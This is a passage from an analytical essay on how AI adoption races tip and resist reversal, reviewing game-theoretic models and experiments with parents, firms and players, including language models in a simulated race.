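where *λ*′ is the speed at which the hazard is rising. With *α* at 0.5 and *r* at 0.1, a hazard that grows at a rate of 0.4 never stops the race, however high it gets, whereas one that grows at a rate of 1 stops it when the hazard is only 0.1. Fudenberg and Koh describe firms that already live with a severe risk as having "nothing left to lose". They also suspect that if a second advanced firm adds to the danger, a firm that stops may encourage its rival to go on, because the race has become safer for the one that remains.

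### Progress behind closed doors

*Racing to Ruin* treats a stop as permanent, so a company mainly needs to know whether a rival has stopped. If companies can restart at any time, each also has to worry that a rival will speed up in secret. Fudenberg and Koh study this problem in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, using a version of their pacing model in which a company keeps each new AI system hidden for a fixed time *L* before releasing it. Only released systems create profits and danger, and rivals can't see a system before its release.

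The threat of a permanent race then deters less, because a firm that breaks an agreement to pace can race for *L* units of time before its rival finds out. The rival meanwhile keeps to the pace of safety research, *g*, so the cheat gains a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*. The cheat keeps this lead because both firms go at full speed from then on.

The lag matters most in the middle range of risk, where racing and pacing are both stable if firms see each other's progress at once. Below that range, pacing fails however short the lag is. Above it, pacing can survive any lag. Within it, pacing can survive only up to a maximum lag. With the values used earlier for that model (*α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5) and a constant hazard above the safety threshold, the maximum is:

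| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives | If one unit is ten years | If one unit is one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 11 months | 1 month |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2 years | 2 months |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 3.5 years | 4 months |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6 years | 7 months |

If the time unit is ten years, a company could keep a system secret for most of a year without making pacing impossible, but if it is one year, so that profits grow much faster, a few months of secrecy may be too much. When the danger is smaller, a firm that cheats has less to fear from the race that follows, so internal progress has to become public sooner. Even prompt disclosure doesn't guarantee pacing, because joint racing is an equilibrium at every disclosure lag.

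A firm may therefore gain by committing to reveal what it has built. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an evaluator inside the company who reports on its internal progress, and they name METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Faster disclosure has no downside in this version of the model, because each firm knows that the other is rational and no one needs to wait for proof. If trust were also low, an evaluator who could quickly confirm that a company had stopped might tempt its rivals to keep going until the confirmation came.

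The calculation also leaves out what a hidden system can do before release. A company can use it for its own research. In May 2026, METR published a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies were using internally. If such a system is dangerous before release, a rival that keeps to the agreement is exposed to the danger before it can respond.

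## Why adoption is harder to reverse than to start

In the ten-firm example, if three firms adopt a capability by mistake, they go back on their own, because each has only two adopting rivals and gains 2 by returning to restraint. But this assumes that going back is free. A firm that has dismissed staff, let skills lapse or dismantled its old systems first has to rehire, retrain or rebuild.

Suppose that going back costs a firm 2, in the same units as its payoffs, while adopting is still free. A firm that has held back still adopts once more than four rivals have. A firm that has already adopted gains 4 − *k* by going back when *k* rivals have adopted, so it now returns only if

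4 − *k* > 2, that is, if *k* < 2.

If reversing cost nothing, a firm would give up the capability when fewer than four of its rivals had adopted it. With the cost, it waits until fewer than two have. Each of the three firms that adopted by mistake has two adopting rivals, so it would gain exactly what reversing costs and has no reason to do it. Economists call this hysteresis, which means that an outcome depends on past conditions as well as present ones. When three of its rivals have adopted, a firm keeps using the capability if it has already adopted but doesn't start if it hasn't.

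The cost also makes a joint return from general adoption harder to organise:

| Cost of going back | An adopter returns if | Firms that must return together before the rest follow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fewer than 4 rivals adopt | 6 |
| 1 | Fewer than 3 rivals adopt | 7 |
| 2 | Fewer than 2 rivals adopt | 8 |
| 3 | No rival adopts | 9 |
| 5 | Never | No group is large enough |

In the last row, the assurance game the firms faced when they started to adopt has become a prisoner's dilemma. A firm would keep adopting even if its nine rivals had all gone back, because its payoff would be 6 from adopting alone and 10 − 5, or 5, from joining them. Yet all ten would be better off if they went back together, with 5 each instead of 1.5.

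Some hysteresis exists even when going back is free. Suppose a subsidy makes adoption more profitable for everyone. If no firm has adopted yet, none will until the subsidy exceeds 4. But once all ten have adopted, none will go back alone until a tax of more than 5 replaces the subsidy, or more than 7 if going back costs 2. A brief subsidy can therefore leave every firm adopting long after it ends. To go back, the firms need only agree to move together, unless going back is costly, in which case they also have to pay for the move.

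### Skills that fade with disuse

Adoption may itself make going back harder. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models people who work either unaided or with AI and who tend to copy others who do better. Their skill grows with practice and erodes when they rely on AI. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a population of experts starts to adopt AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. Once everybody relies on AI and has lost the skill, people return to unaided work only if the value of AI-assisted work falls below about 0.32. Without skill loss, both changes would happen at 1.

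Returning to unaided work is difficult because a person who quits AI starts with almost no skill, so few others imitate them. The skill grows back with practice, but the person may go back to AI first. The population returns to unaided work only if each person who quits is imitated, on average, by more than one AI user before going back to AI.

The speed of relearning therefore matters most for the return. Doubling it raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, while the speed of forgetting has no effect on that threshold. But faster forgetting makes it easier to become dependent on AI. When AI-assisted work is worth 0.6 and skills have had time to adjust, the population tips towards AI once about 71% of people use it. If skills fade four times as fast, the tipping point falls to about 48%.

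A temporary advantage can be enough to make high AI use persist. Lambiotte simulated a period, perhaps of low prices, in which the value of AI-assisted work rose from 0.6 to 1.2 and then fell back. When the period lasted 15 units of time, every simulated population returned to low AI use, but when it lasted 17, every one stayed at high use. If people reconsider their choice about once a week, roughly two more weeks of low prices, after about 15 weeks, would turn temporary use into lasting dependence.

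In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) also assume that AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things, which makes adoption easier to reverse. In their main example, adoption jumps when the benefit of AI reaches about 0.925 and drops back only when it falls to about 0.325. That calculation assigns everyone the average skill, but people who still work without AI are more skilled than average, which makes a return to unaided work easier. A strong enough penalty for sameness removes the gap between the two thresholds, so AI systems with more varied output could make adoption harder to reverse by weakening that penalty.

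Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so these numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not predict when any profession will lose its skills. Frigerio and colleagues cite experiments in which AI help with mathematics and reading could make people perform worse later without it, but the experiments were too short to show lasting loss.

### Fund managers who follow the crowd

In financial markets, a jump in adoption could endanger people who never chose to use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) models investors who rely on either AI or human judgement. AI systems built on similar data make similar errors, so they push prices in the same direction. Those prices affect the real value of assets, for instance through the cost of borrowing, and the systems retrain on the results, so their errors can look like good predictions.

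Fund managers also worry about their careers. A manager who does badly is less likely to be fired if others did badly with the same strategy, so each gains more from using AI as more of the others use it. When career pressure passes a critical level, the equilibrium in which managers use a mix of methods disappears and adoption jumps. Relying on AI then erodes human judgement, which becomes a worse alternative the longer managers neglect it.

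Meng and Chen attribute the irreversibility to this loss of skill and argue that without it, lower career pressure would immediately bring back the mixed market. This claim is too strong, because at moderate levels of pressure their own model has two stable outcomes, one with low adoption and one with high. If pressure rises past the critical level and then falls back to moderate, high adoption is still an equilibrium and no manager has a reason to abandon it individually, just as with the ten firms when they can go back without loss. Skill loss widens the gap between the two tipping points and means that managers take a loss by going back even if they do so together.

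In the paper's simulation, investors took about 8 years to move towards AI and more than 15 to return after career pressure had gone. The simulated market was less extreme than the theory, with the share of investors using AI rising from 10% to only about 40%. The paper also reports that the average similarity of large American investment managers' actual portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in the following six years, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. This rise fits the prediction that AI makes investors more alike, but it could have other causes, and it does not test whether investors could go back.

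### The argument about keyboards

Economists have argued since the 1980s about whether history can trap people in a bad technology. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned the QWERTY layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. The rival Dvorak keyboard never displaced it, although US Navy tests in the 1940s suggested that retraining a typist would pay for itself within ten days.

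W. Brian Arthur gave the general argument in 1989. As Hila (2026) summarises it in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, an inferior product can become the better choice once most people use it, because of learning, economies of scale and the benefits of using what others use. Suppose one technology is worth 5 to its first user and gains 0.1 with each further user, while another starts at 3 and gains 0.2. Each newcomer who looks only at present value picks the first technology. After 100 users it is worth 15. The other would have been worth 23 with the same number of users, but the next person to choose it would get only 3.

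*The Fable of the Keys* (1990), by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, disputes the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard's survival against August Dvorak's supposedly better design. The Navy tests that favoured Dvorak's keyboard were poorly designed, and Dvorak, who had a financial interest in it, was probably involved in them. A government test in 1956 found no case for retraining typists. Liebowitz and Margolis later also questioned whether Betamax was better than VHS, the video format that beat it. More generally, they argued that if a switch would bring large gains, somebody can usually profit by organising it, for example by lending out the better machines or paying for the training. People who stay with an old technology may have judged correctly that switching costs more than it is worth.

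This objection weakens the case for expecting markets to choose badly between two keyboards, but it has less force against hysteresis in risky AI. It assumes that somebody can collect the gains from a switch, whereas much of the gain from abandoning a dangerous capability would go to outsiders who pay nobody for it. Hysteresis also doesn't require a mistake, since in the ten-firm example a firm that refuses to pay 5 to go back has calculated correctly.

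### How fast to adopt what may be permanent

If some adopters will be unable to go back, it makes sense to learn about the danger before everyone has adopted. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies an economy whose sectors can each move from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some of the sectors using it would then be unable to give it up. The paper gives the example of secondary schools, where it may be impossible to remove language models even if they prove to harm learning.

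In their model, a sector should switch only when its immediate yearly gain exceeds

chance that the technology is dangerous × yearly chance that the danger then appears × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck.

In their numerical example, the first three numbers start at 20%, 5% and 50%, so a sector should count 0.5% of the possible loss against each year of use. Each year without a disaster is slight evidence of safety, so the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years and about 3% after 40. The best policy is therefore to start with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and add the others as confidence grows. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should take a little over 40 years.

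If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement makes the technology more attractive, but Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong. With future losses discounted at 4% a year, a loss that starts at 1 a year and grows with the technology has a present value of about 71 at the slower rate of improvement and 500 at the faster one. Waiting also gives up a smaller share of the benefit, because more of it lies far in the future. The result holds only for large damage. In sectors where the damage from a disaster would be smaller than the value of what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner.

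Private firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage from a disaster. In one illustration, a disaster would cost society four times the sector's output, but a firm counts only half of that as its own loss. With the slower rate of improvement, the firm in the model adopts after about 29 years, when waiting about 40 would be best for society. Firms in this model don't respond to each other, so they adopt too early entirely because of the damage they don't bear. A tipping point would make the problem worse, because firms that adopted too early would draw in others.

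Waiting is useful only if people can learn about the danger without using the technology widely. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows up only in real use. In an example with two equally weighted periods, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, and also damage of 3 per period if the technology is harmful. If adoption is reversible, society should adopt fully at once even when the chance of harm is 45%. It loses 0.35 on average in the first period, but it learns whether the technology is harmful and can stop using it if so, which gives an expected gain of 0.55 in the second.

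The case for caution returns if adoption can't be reversed. With the same numbers, society should not adopt at all if the chance of harm is 45%. If the chance is one in three, it should adopt halfway in the first period, whereas it should adopt fully if it could reverse the decision. So Gans's disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is partly about how much a laboratory test can reveal and how easily users can stop, which are factual questions.

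A trial of the kind Gans favours has a further problem when firms respond to one another. If five of the ten firms take part, the other five gain by adopting before the results are in. To remain a trial, it has to include too few firms to reach the tipping point, and those firms need to be able to reverse adoption easily.

### What can be undone in AI

Pausing a training run is the easiest step to undo. Developers routinely save copies of a partly trained model, so they can stop and resume later. During a pause, their chips sit idle, they lose time, and they may fall behind their rivals. But the ease of resuming also makes restraint fragile, because a developer can end a pause as soon as it loses confidence in its rivals.

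A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from customers, but rivals will still know that such a model is possible and keep anything they have learned from its output. Customers may also have built their work around it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation can keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off, yet find this very hard to do because it has no workable alternative. It recommends independent fallback systems, staff who keep their expertise, and rehearsed procedures for changing over. In the ten-firm example, taking these measures in advance would make it easier for firms to go back.

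A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can stop distributing them but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded. Anyone with a copy can run the model, copy it again or remove its safeguards. This matters most where the first adopter creates all the danger, because other firms then gain by following. If the first adopter releases weights, it cannot undo the danger by changing its mind later, and general restraint may no longer be possible. The damage depends on the model. Releasing weights that do little harm today gives rivals no reason to abandon restraint on more powerful systems, and defences against a released model can improve while the model stays the same.

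A reorganised workforce lies in between. A firm can rehire and retrain, but slowly, and only while somebody can still teach the work. In one set of simulations of Lambiotte's model, skill held by people who still worked unaided did about three times as much to bring about a return to unaided work as the same amount held by AI users, whose skill kept fading. A firm that wants to be able to stop using AI may therefore do better to keep some staff working without it than to rely on what its AI users remember. Training people who give up AI would also help, because it speeds up relearning. Tools that only slow the loss of skill would not change the point at which a dependent population returns to unaided work, but they would give it more time before a temporary advantage locked it into using AI.

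## Evidence that rivals' adoption raises the pressure to adopt

Most of the models so far assume that adoption becomes more attractive when rivals adopt. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested this on parents, firms and people playing a simplified AI race, and the results mostly support it. A tipping point also requires adoption to be a bad choice when rivals are holding back, and few of the experiments looked at that case.

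### Parents and AI subscriptions

The clearest evidence comes from *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), which reports two main experiments with 1,992 parents of teenagers in the United States, Britain and Canada. Parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month premium subscription to a leading AI model, worth $60, for their teenager's education. Each parent gave a separate price for the cases where 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the other teenagers in their state used AI.

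The answers had real consequences for one parent in a hundred. A computer drew a random sum. The parent got the subscription if their price was higher than that sum, and otherwise got the money. Under this rule nobody can gain by naming a false price. Only parents who understood the rule, about half of those who tried, could continue.

In the first experiment, with 993 American parents, the average price rose by $1.83 for every ten-percentage-point increase in use by other teenagers. Between 20% and 80% use, it rose by about $11, or more than 60%.

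The researchers also tested whether a warning would reduce demand. They told all 993 parents that AI improves students' writing and language work while they use it. About half the parents also read about a field experiment in which students who had learned with AI scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning once they had to work without it. On average, parents who read this warning came to expect that AI would harm students' thinking skills, while the others still expected it to help. Yet the warned parents' average price was only 36 cents lower, a difference that could easily be chance, and their price rose just as steeply with other teenagers' use of AI. The warning did increase support for a general ban, with 57% of the warned parents saying they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44% of the others.

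A parent who refuses the subscription protects their own child's skills, whereas a firm that drops out in the models of shared catastrophe still faces the disaster. The reason warnings can fail in those models therefore doesn't apply here. Bursztyn and colleagues think that worry about falling behind in the short run outweighs the long-run harm. When they left out the sentence about AI's benefits in their second experiment, the warning reduced demand somewhat more, but the effect was still modest.

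The percentages imply that about 500 parents in the first experiment would have preferred a ban, and 458 of them let their own teenager use AI. When the researchers asked these 458 why, the most common type of answer, given by about 20%, was that the teenager would otherwise fall behind. The researchers consider 20% a lower bound because short written answers are an imprecise measure. But many of the other answers showed no conflict between preferring a ban and allowing use. Some parents allowed AI only outside schoolwork or under supervision, and some said they had no control over it.

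Parents might also pay more because widespread use suggests that AI is good. In that case, news that more teenagers use it should improve parents' opinion of the product and weaken their support for a ban. Bursztyn and colleagues tested this with 674 other American parents. They told some that about 40% of teenagers in their state used AI and others that about 80% did. Each figure was true of a sample drawn from earlier surveys. The second group's estimates of teenage use were 15 points higher, but it rated the product only 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale and was about as likely to support a ban. Neither difference was statistically significant. Such inferences about quality are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, but they may account for some of the $11, because this experiment did not measure what parents would pay.

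### When nobody else adopts

Bursztyn and colleagues write that the parents' situation "resembles a prisoner's dilemma". They say parents would collectively prefer that no child used AI at school, but each has a reason to allow it if they expect other parents to allow it. This description fits an assurance game equally well, in which parents would refuse AI if no other teenager used it.

The main experiments did not go below 20%. The reported figures imply an average price of about $17 at that level, and if the trend continued to zero, parents would still pay about $13. This would fit a prisoner's dilemma, as with the ten firms whose gain from adopting was positive even when no rival had adopted. But the price is a poor guide to what parents want for their children. The researchers could not ensure that the teenager rather than the parent would use the subscription, and a parent who wanted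 to keep AI away from a child could not offer less than $0.

A smaller experiment points the other way. The researchers asked 200 parents how likely they would be to let their child use AI if no other children in the class did. Most said they would not, as players in an assurance game would. This is weak evidence because the question was hypothetical and exploratory, and all 200 parents had just read the warning about lost skills.

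Both results could be right if parents differ. Some may want AI for their child whatever other parents do, while others give in only when most of the class has it. The outcome would then depend on how many parents have low thresholds, as in Granovetter's crowds, and that number cannot be inferred from an average price.

Some of the same researchers had already found a similar conflict among social media users. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) call a product a "product market trap" if its active users would prefer it not to exist. They offered American college students real money to give up TikTok or Instagram. Their summary for the Brookings Institution, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), reports that TikTok users valued four weeks of their own access at $55 on average, but would have paid an average of $24 to switch TikTok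 off for everyone on their campus, including themselves. The most common reason these users gave for using it anyway was fear of missing out.

If users only made the platform better for one another, they would want everybody to stay, so the $24 suggests that the platform also makes life worse for people who stay off it. The researchers point out that a company can then raise demand for its product by making life without it more unpleasant.

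The TikTok figures lean towards a prisoner's dilemma. When fewer other students on campus used the platform, users still valued access at $39. They had less reason to stay, but still enough that a voluntary agreement to leave would have been hard to keep, at least until many more had left.

### Firms and their competitors

If two firms in the same industry start using AI in the same year, one may have followed the other, or both may have reacted to a common shock, such as a better model or a lower price. A correlation between firms' adoption cannot distinguish these explanations, but an experiment can, by changing only what some firms believe about their competitors.

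*Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,316 firms in twelve European Union countries, run through a regular survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. Each firm first guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI by mid-2025 in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. The true share averaged about 28%, and firms underestimated their own country's share by 14 percentage points. The researchers then gave a random half of the firms the correct figures, and asked all the firms how many competitors they expected to invest in AI and how much of their own investment over the next twelve months would go to it.

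The informed firms planned to put 10.1% of their investment into AI, and the others 8.3%. The firms that got the figures were chosen at random, so a common shock cannot explain the gap. The researchers estimate that when a firm expects one more percentage point of its domestic competitors to invest in AI, it raises AI's share of its own planned investment by 0.57 percentage points. Expectations about foreign firms had no significant effect.

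Pressure is harder to distinguish from learning. A firm may invest because it fears losing customers to competitors, or because their investment suggests that AI is profitable. Domestic firms are usually closer competitors than foreign ones, but they also work under more similar conditions, so their choices are better evidence of what would be profitable at home. The weak response to foreign firms therefore fits both explanations. The best evidence for pressure is that firms responded more strongly to domestic competitors in less concentrated markets, since a monopolist could still learn from other firms but would have no competitors to fear. Baumann and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive. Knowledge of AI also spreads without pressure, for example when firms hire each other's staff. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) studies this channel and finds slightly higher sales, for the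 same inputs, at firms that can draw on a larger pool of AI skills.

Even if all of the effect were pressure, it would not establish a tipping point. In the model that Baumann and colleagues use, firms choose how much to adopt, and each matches only a fraction *λ* of any rise in average adoption. Suppose that *λ* is 0.6 and that a price cut leads every firm to adopt one unit more. Each firm then adds 0.6 because the others have adopted more, then 0.36 because of that increase, and so on. The total rise is

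1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

Competition makes the price cut raise adoption two and a half times as much, but adoption still settles at a single new level and falls back if the price rises again, provided that firms can reverse adoption at no cost. Adoption can have two stable levels only if, over some range, firms respond more than one for one to their rivals' adoption. We can't tell from the estimate of 0.57 whether such a range exists, because it compares a share of competitors with a share of a firm's budget.

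An earlier experiment comes closer to a like-for-like comparison. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) also told a random half of surveyed firms the true rates at which competitors had adopted AI and robotics. About 93% of the firms had underestimated the rate for at least one of the two technologies, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Among the informed firms, 44.3% then planned to adopt robotics by 2027, compared with 37.6% of the others. The researchers estimate that each additional percentage point of expected adoption by competitors raised a firm's own planned adoption of robotics by 0.735 points. This response is below one for one, but it is strong enough to multiply an outside push to adopt almost fourfold if it held everywhere. The response could still be steeper than this average near a tipping point.

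For AI, the same experiment found no significant effect, although Cullen and colleagues could not rule out a modest one. Only the later of the two experiments found that firms respond to competitors' use of AI, and it measured a different outcome, the share of investment rather than the decision to adopt.

Both experiments recorded plans, which firms may not carry out. Company disclosures are not clearly a better measure, because competition can distort them. *Caught up in the AI rat race* examines whether pressure from rivals leads public companies to exaggerate their AI investments ("AI washing") or play them down to hide them from competitors ("AI hushing"). Researchers who rely on disclosures might therefore mistake pressure to talk about AI for pressure to adopt it.

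### A race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play competing developers. Their main analysis covers 338 people, recruited online and matched in pairs. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the points.

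A winner who had always chosen Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing all their earnings, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and losers did not face it at all.

Two players who always choose safe each expect 50 points from the shared prize and 9 from the rounds, a total of 59. Two who always choose unsafe each expect 50 + 18 = 68 if they escape the penalty, or 68(1 − *p*) when the maximum risk is *p*. The two totals are equal when *p* is about 13%. Above that threshold, joint safety earns each player more points, even though each round alone is a deadlock.

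If the players had to choose one kind of development for the whole race, the three groups would have been playing two different games:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Assurance game |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Assurance game |

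If players had to commit to one strategy for the whole race, always-safe and always-unsafe play would both be equilibria at maximum risks between about 52% and 92%. But players could change their choice every round, which restores the temptation to cheat. Against a rival who is always safe, a player can choose Unsafe once and win by half a step. At a maximum risk of 60%, a single unsafe choice in a nine-round race carries a penalty risk of only about 7%. Unconditional safety is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. Real developers can also cut corners just a little, and the game remains an assurance game only if players cannot do this.

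Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that players' general attitude to risk would help predict their choices. Neither prediction held. After the first round, players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. Players in the 10% group chose it 64% of the time, but the lower risk may not explain the difference. The researchers added that group later, and about 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

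The strongest predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe was the rival's last move. In most versions of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly twice as high after the rival had done so. This fits the idea that unsafe development spreads from one competitor to the other, but the researchers looked for the pattern only after their predictions had failed. In a version of the analysis that allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the estimated effect is also about half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance.

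The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each step they were behind. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a version of the analysis that left out the player's first choice of the race. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those further behind were, if anything, less likely to choose it again. Position also depends on past choices, since a player who often chooses Unsafe tends to be ahead. The experiment therefore cannot establish that falling behind causes people to take risks.

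### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, August 2026) compared how seven language models and the human players played the race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

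GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, at 54%, but its choices followed a different pattern. In a statistical model trained to predict each population's next choice, the rival's last move accounted for 48% of the prediction for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano's choices depended more on who was ahead. Gemini 3 Flash responded mainly to the maximum risk, choosing Unsafe every time when that risk was 10% and 54% of the time when it was 90%.

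A common shock can look like pressure from a rival, as it did when two copies of Claude Opus 5 played each other. Both copies faced the same maximum risk, and Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when that risk was low and almost never when it was high. Their choices therefore matched without either needing to react to the other, yet the rival's last move seemed to account for 43% of the prediction.

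Adding rivals did not steadily increase how often the models chose Unsafe. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these figures do not isolate the effect of competition.

The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. When the researchers described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, scores on a risk-attitude test taken before the race had almost no connection with how they played. It is also unclear how well language models follow the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of those that required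 updating the state of the race. The results could matter to a company that let AI agents make competitive decisions, but they are a poor guide to what its human executives would do.

### From parents and players to AI developers

Bursztyn and colleagues extend their argument from parents to companies and countries. They suggest that a firm that expects others to invest in data centres may also invest, for fear of falling behind, even if the investment is unprofitable in itself. Their experiments did not test this, and parents differ from AI developers in ways that affect the comparison.

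Parents may feel just as much pressure as developers while having far less chance of changing what others do. A parent is one of thousands and cannot expect other families to notice if one teenager goes without AI, whereas a leading developer has a handful of close rivals who watch what it does and might hold back if it did. Like developers, the players in the race experiment could see and respond to each other's moves, but they were strangers who could not talk, and they were playing for a few pounds.

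Parents can also protect their children by holding back, and players could protect themselves the same way, but a cautious developer is still exposed to a disaster that a rival causes. People who adopt even when holding back would protect them might be even less willing to hold back alone when it wouldn't protect them.

The firms in the European survey make real commercial decisions, but most are only beginning to use AI. About 30% reported no use, and only 9% reported significant use. Their planned investments need not involve any capability whose risks are out of control, so their answers are evidence about competitive pressure, not about how much danger a firm would accept. Their weak response to foreign firms also does not mean that American developers would ignore Chinese ones, because many of the surveyed firms may hardly compete with firms abroad, whereas the leading AI developers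 sell to customers around the world.

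## Evidence on how large a group must be to tip the rest

The parents, firms and players in those experiments reacted to what others did, but nobody tried to change a whole group's behaviour. Other researchers have tried this with simpler choices. They let a group settle on one behaviour, gave some members a reason to abandon it, and watched whether the rest followed.

### A committed quarter

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) placed 194 people recruited online in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, a computer paired the members at random and showed both partners the same picture of a face, and each typed a name for it. Each partner gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Members saw only their own choice and their partner's. Every group soon settled on one name. A few confederates of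 the researchers, whom the other members could not identify, then all typed the same alternative name in every round.

In five groups, the confederates made up less than 25% of the members, and on average only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups, minorities of 25% to 27% converted between 72% and 100% of the others, and a minority of 31% converted everybody. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

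When a quarter of the group was committed to the new name, about three in four partners still typed the old one. A member could expect to gain about 5 cents a round by typing the old name and to lose about 5 cents by typing the new one, so anyone who knew these proportions had no immediate reason to switch. But members knew only what their own partners had typed. *Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018) assumes that each person types the name that was most common among their last 12 partners, a rule that correctly predicts about 80% of the members' choices.

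Under that rule, a member switches when at least seven of their last twelve partners were committed. The chance of this at any given moment is about 0.4% if a fifth of the group is committed and 1.4% if a quarter is. Over dozens of rounds, a few members switch by chance and then use the new name with others. In large simulated groups, the new name takes over once about 24% are committed. This threshold rises to 40% if people remember their last hundred partners, and falls below 10% if a match on the new name is worth twice as much as a match on the old one. Centola and colleagues say that 25% is not a universal value.

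Unlike these members, AI developers know who their few rivals are and which systems each has released, so they don't have to judge the whole industry from a dozen chance meetings. If a quarter of them held back, the others would see that three-quarters had not.

### When going first is costly

The members of those groups had no reason to care which name won. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied groups whose members earned more from one choice than the other. They divided 1,020 students into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, students met a random partner and chose blue or green. At first everybody earned more from blue, and every group settled on it. The students' preferences then changed, a few at a time, until all of them would earn more from green, and everybody knew that this was happening.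 But a student whose partner chose the other colour paid a penalty, which was larger the more people in the group chose the partner's colour, so the first to switch to green paid the most.

The tipping threshold is the share of the group that must choose green before green pays immediately. Call that share *q*, and suppose that the penalty is *p* times the share of students choosing the other colour. A student who picks green meets a blue partner with probability 1 − *q* and then loses *p*(1 − *q*), an expected loss of *p*(1 − *q*)². For a student who picks blue, the expected loss is *pq*². The difference is *p*(1 − 2*q*). If green is worth *b* more than blue, it pays when *b* exceeds that difference, that is, when

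*q* > 1/2 − *b*/(2*p*).

A larger benefit or a smaller penalty lowers the threshold. With no benefit, the threshold is 50%, as it would be in the naming game for a member who knew the totals. The 25% in the naming experiment is instead the share of people who must be ready to lose money indefinitely.

The researchers ran six groups under each of nine conditions:

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that switched to green |
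|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of members' preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information on preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of 10 | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for backing the winning colour longest | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant news of others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

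In a group of 20, thresholds of 30% and 43% differ by fewer than three students, yet every group switched at 30% and none did at 43%. The difference comes from how many students are willing to go first. A student may accept a loss now in the hope of making the group switch sooner. If a student expects to bring the switch forward by *γ* rounds, the share of others that student waits for before switching falls to 1/2 − (1 + *γ*)*b*/(2*p*). With the spread of *γ* that Andreoni and colleagues fitted to their data, more than half of the students who preferred green would go first at a 30% threshold, but only about one in a hundred would at 43%.

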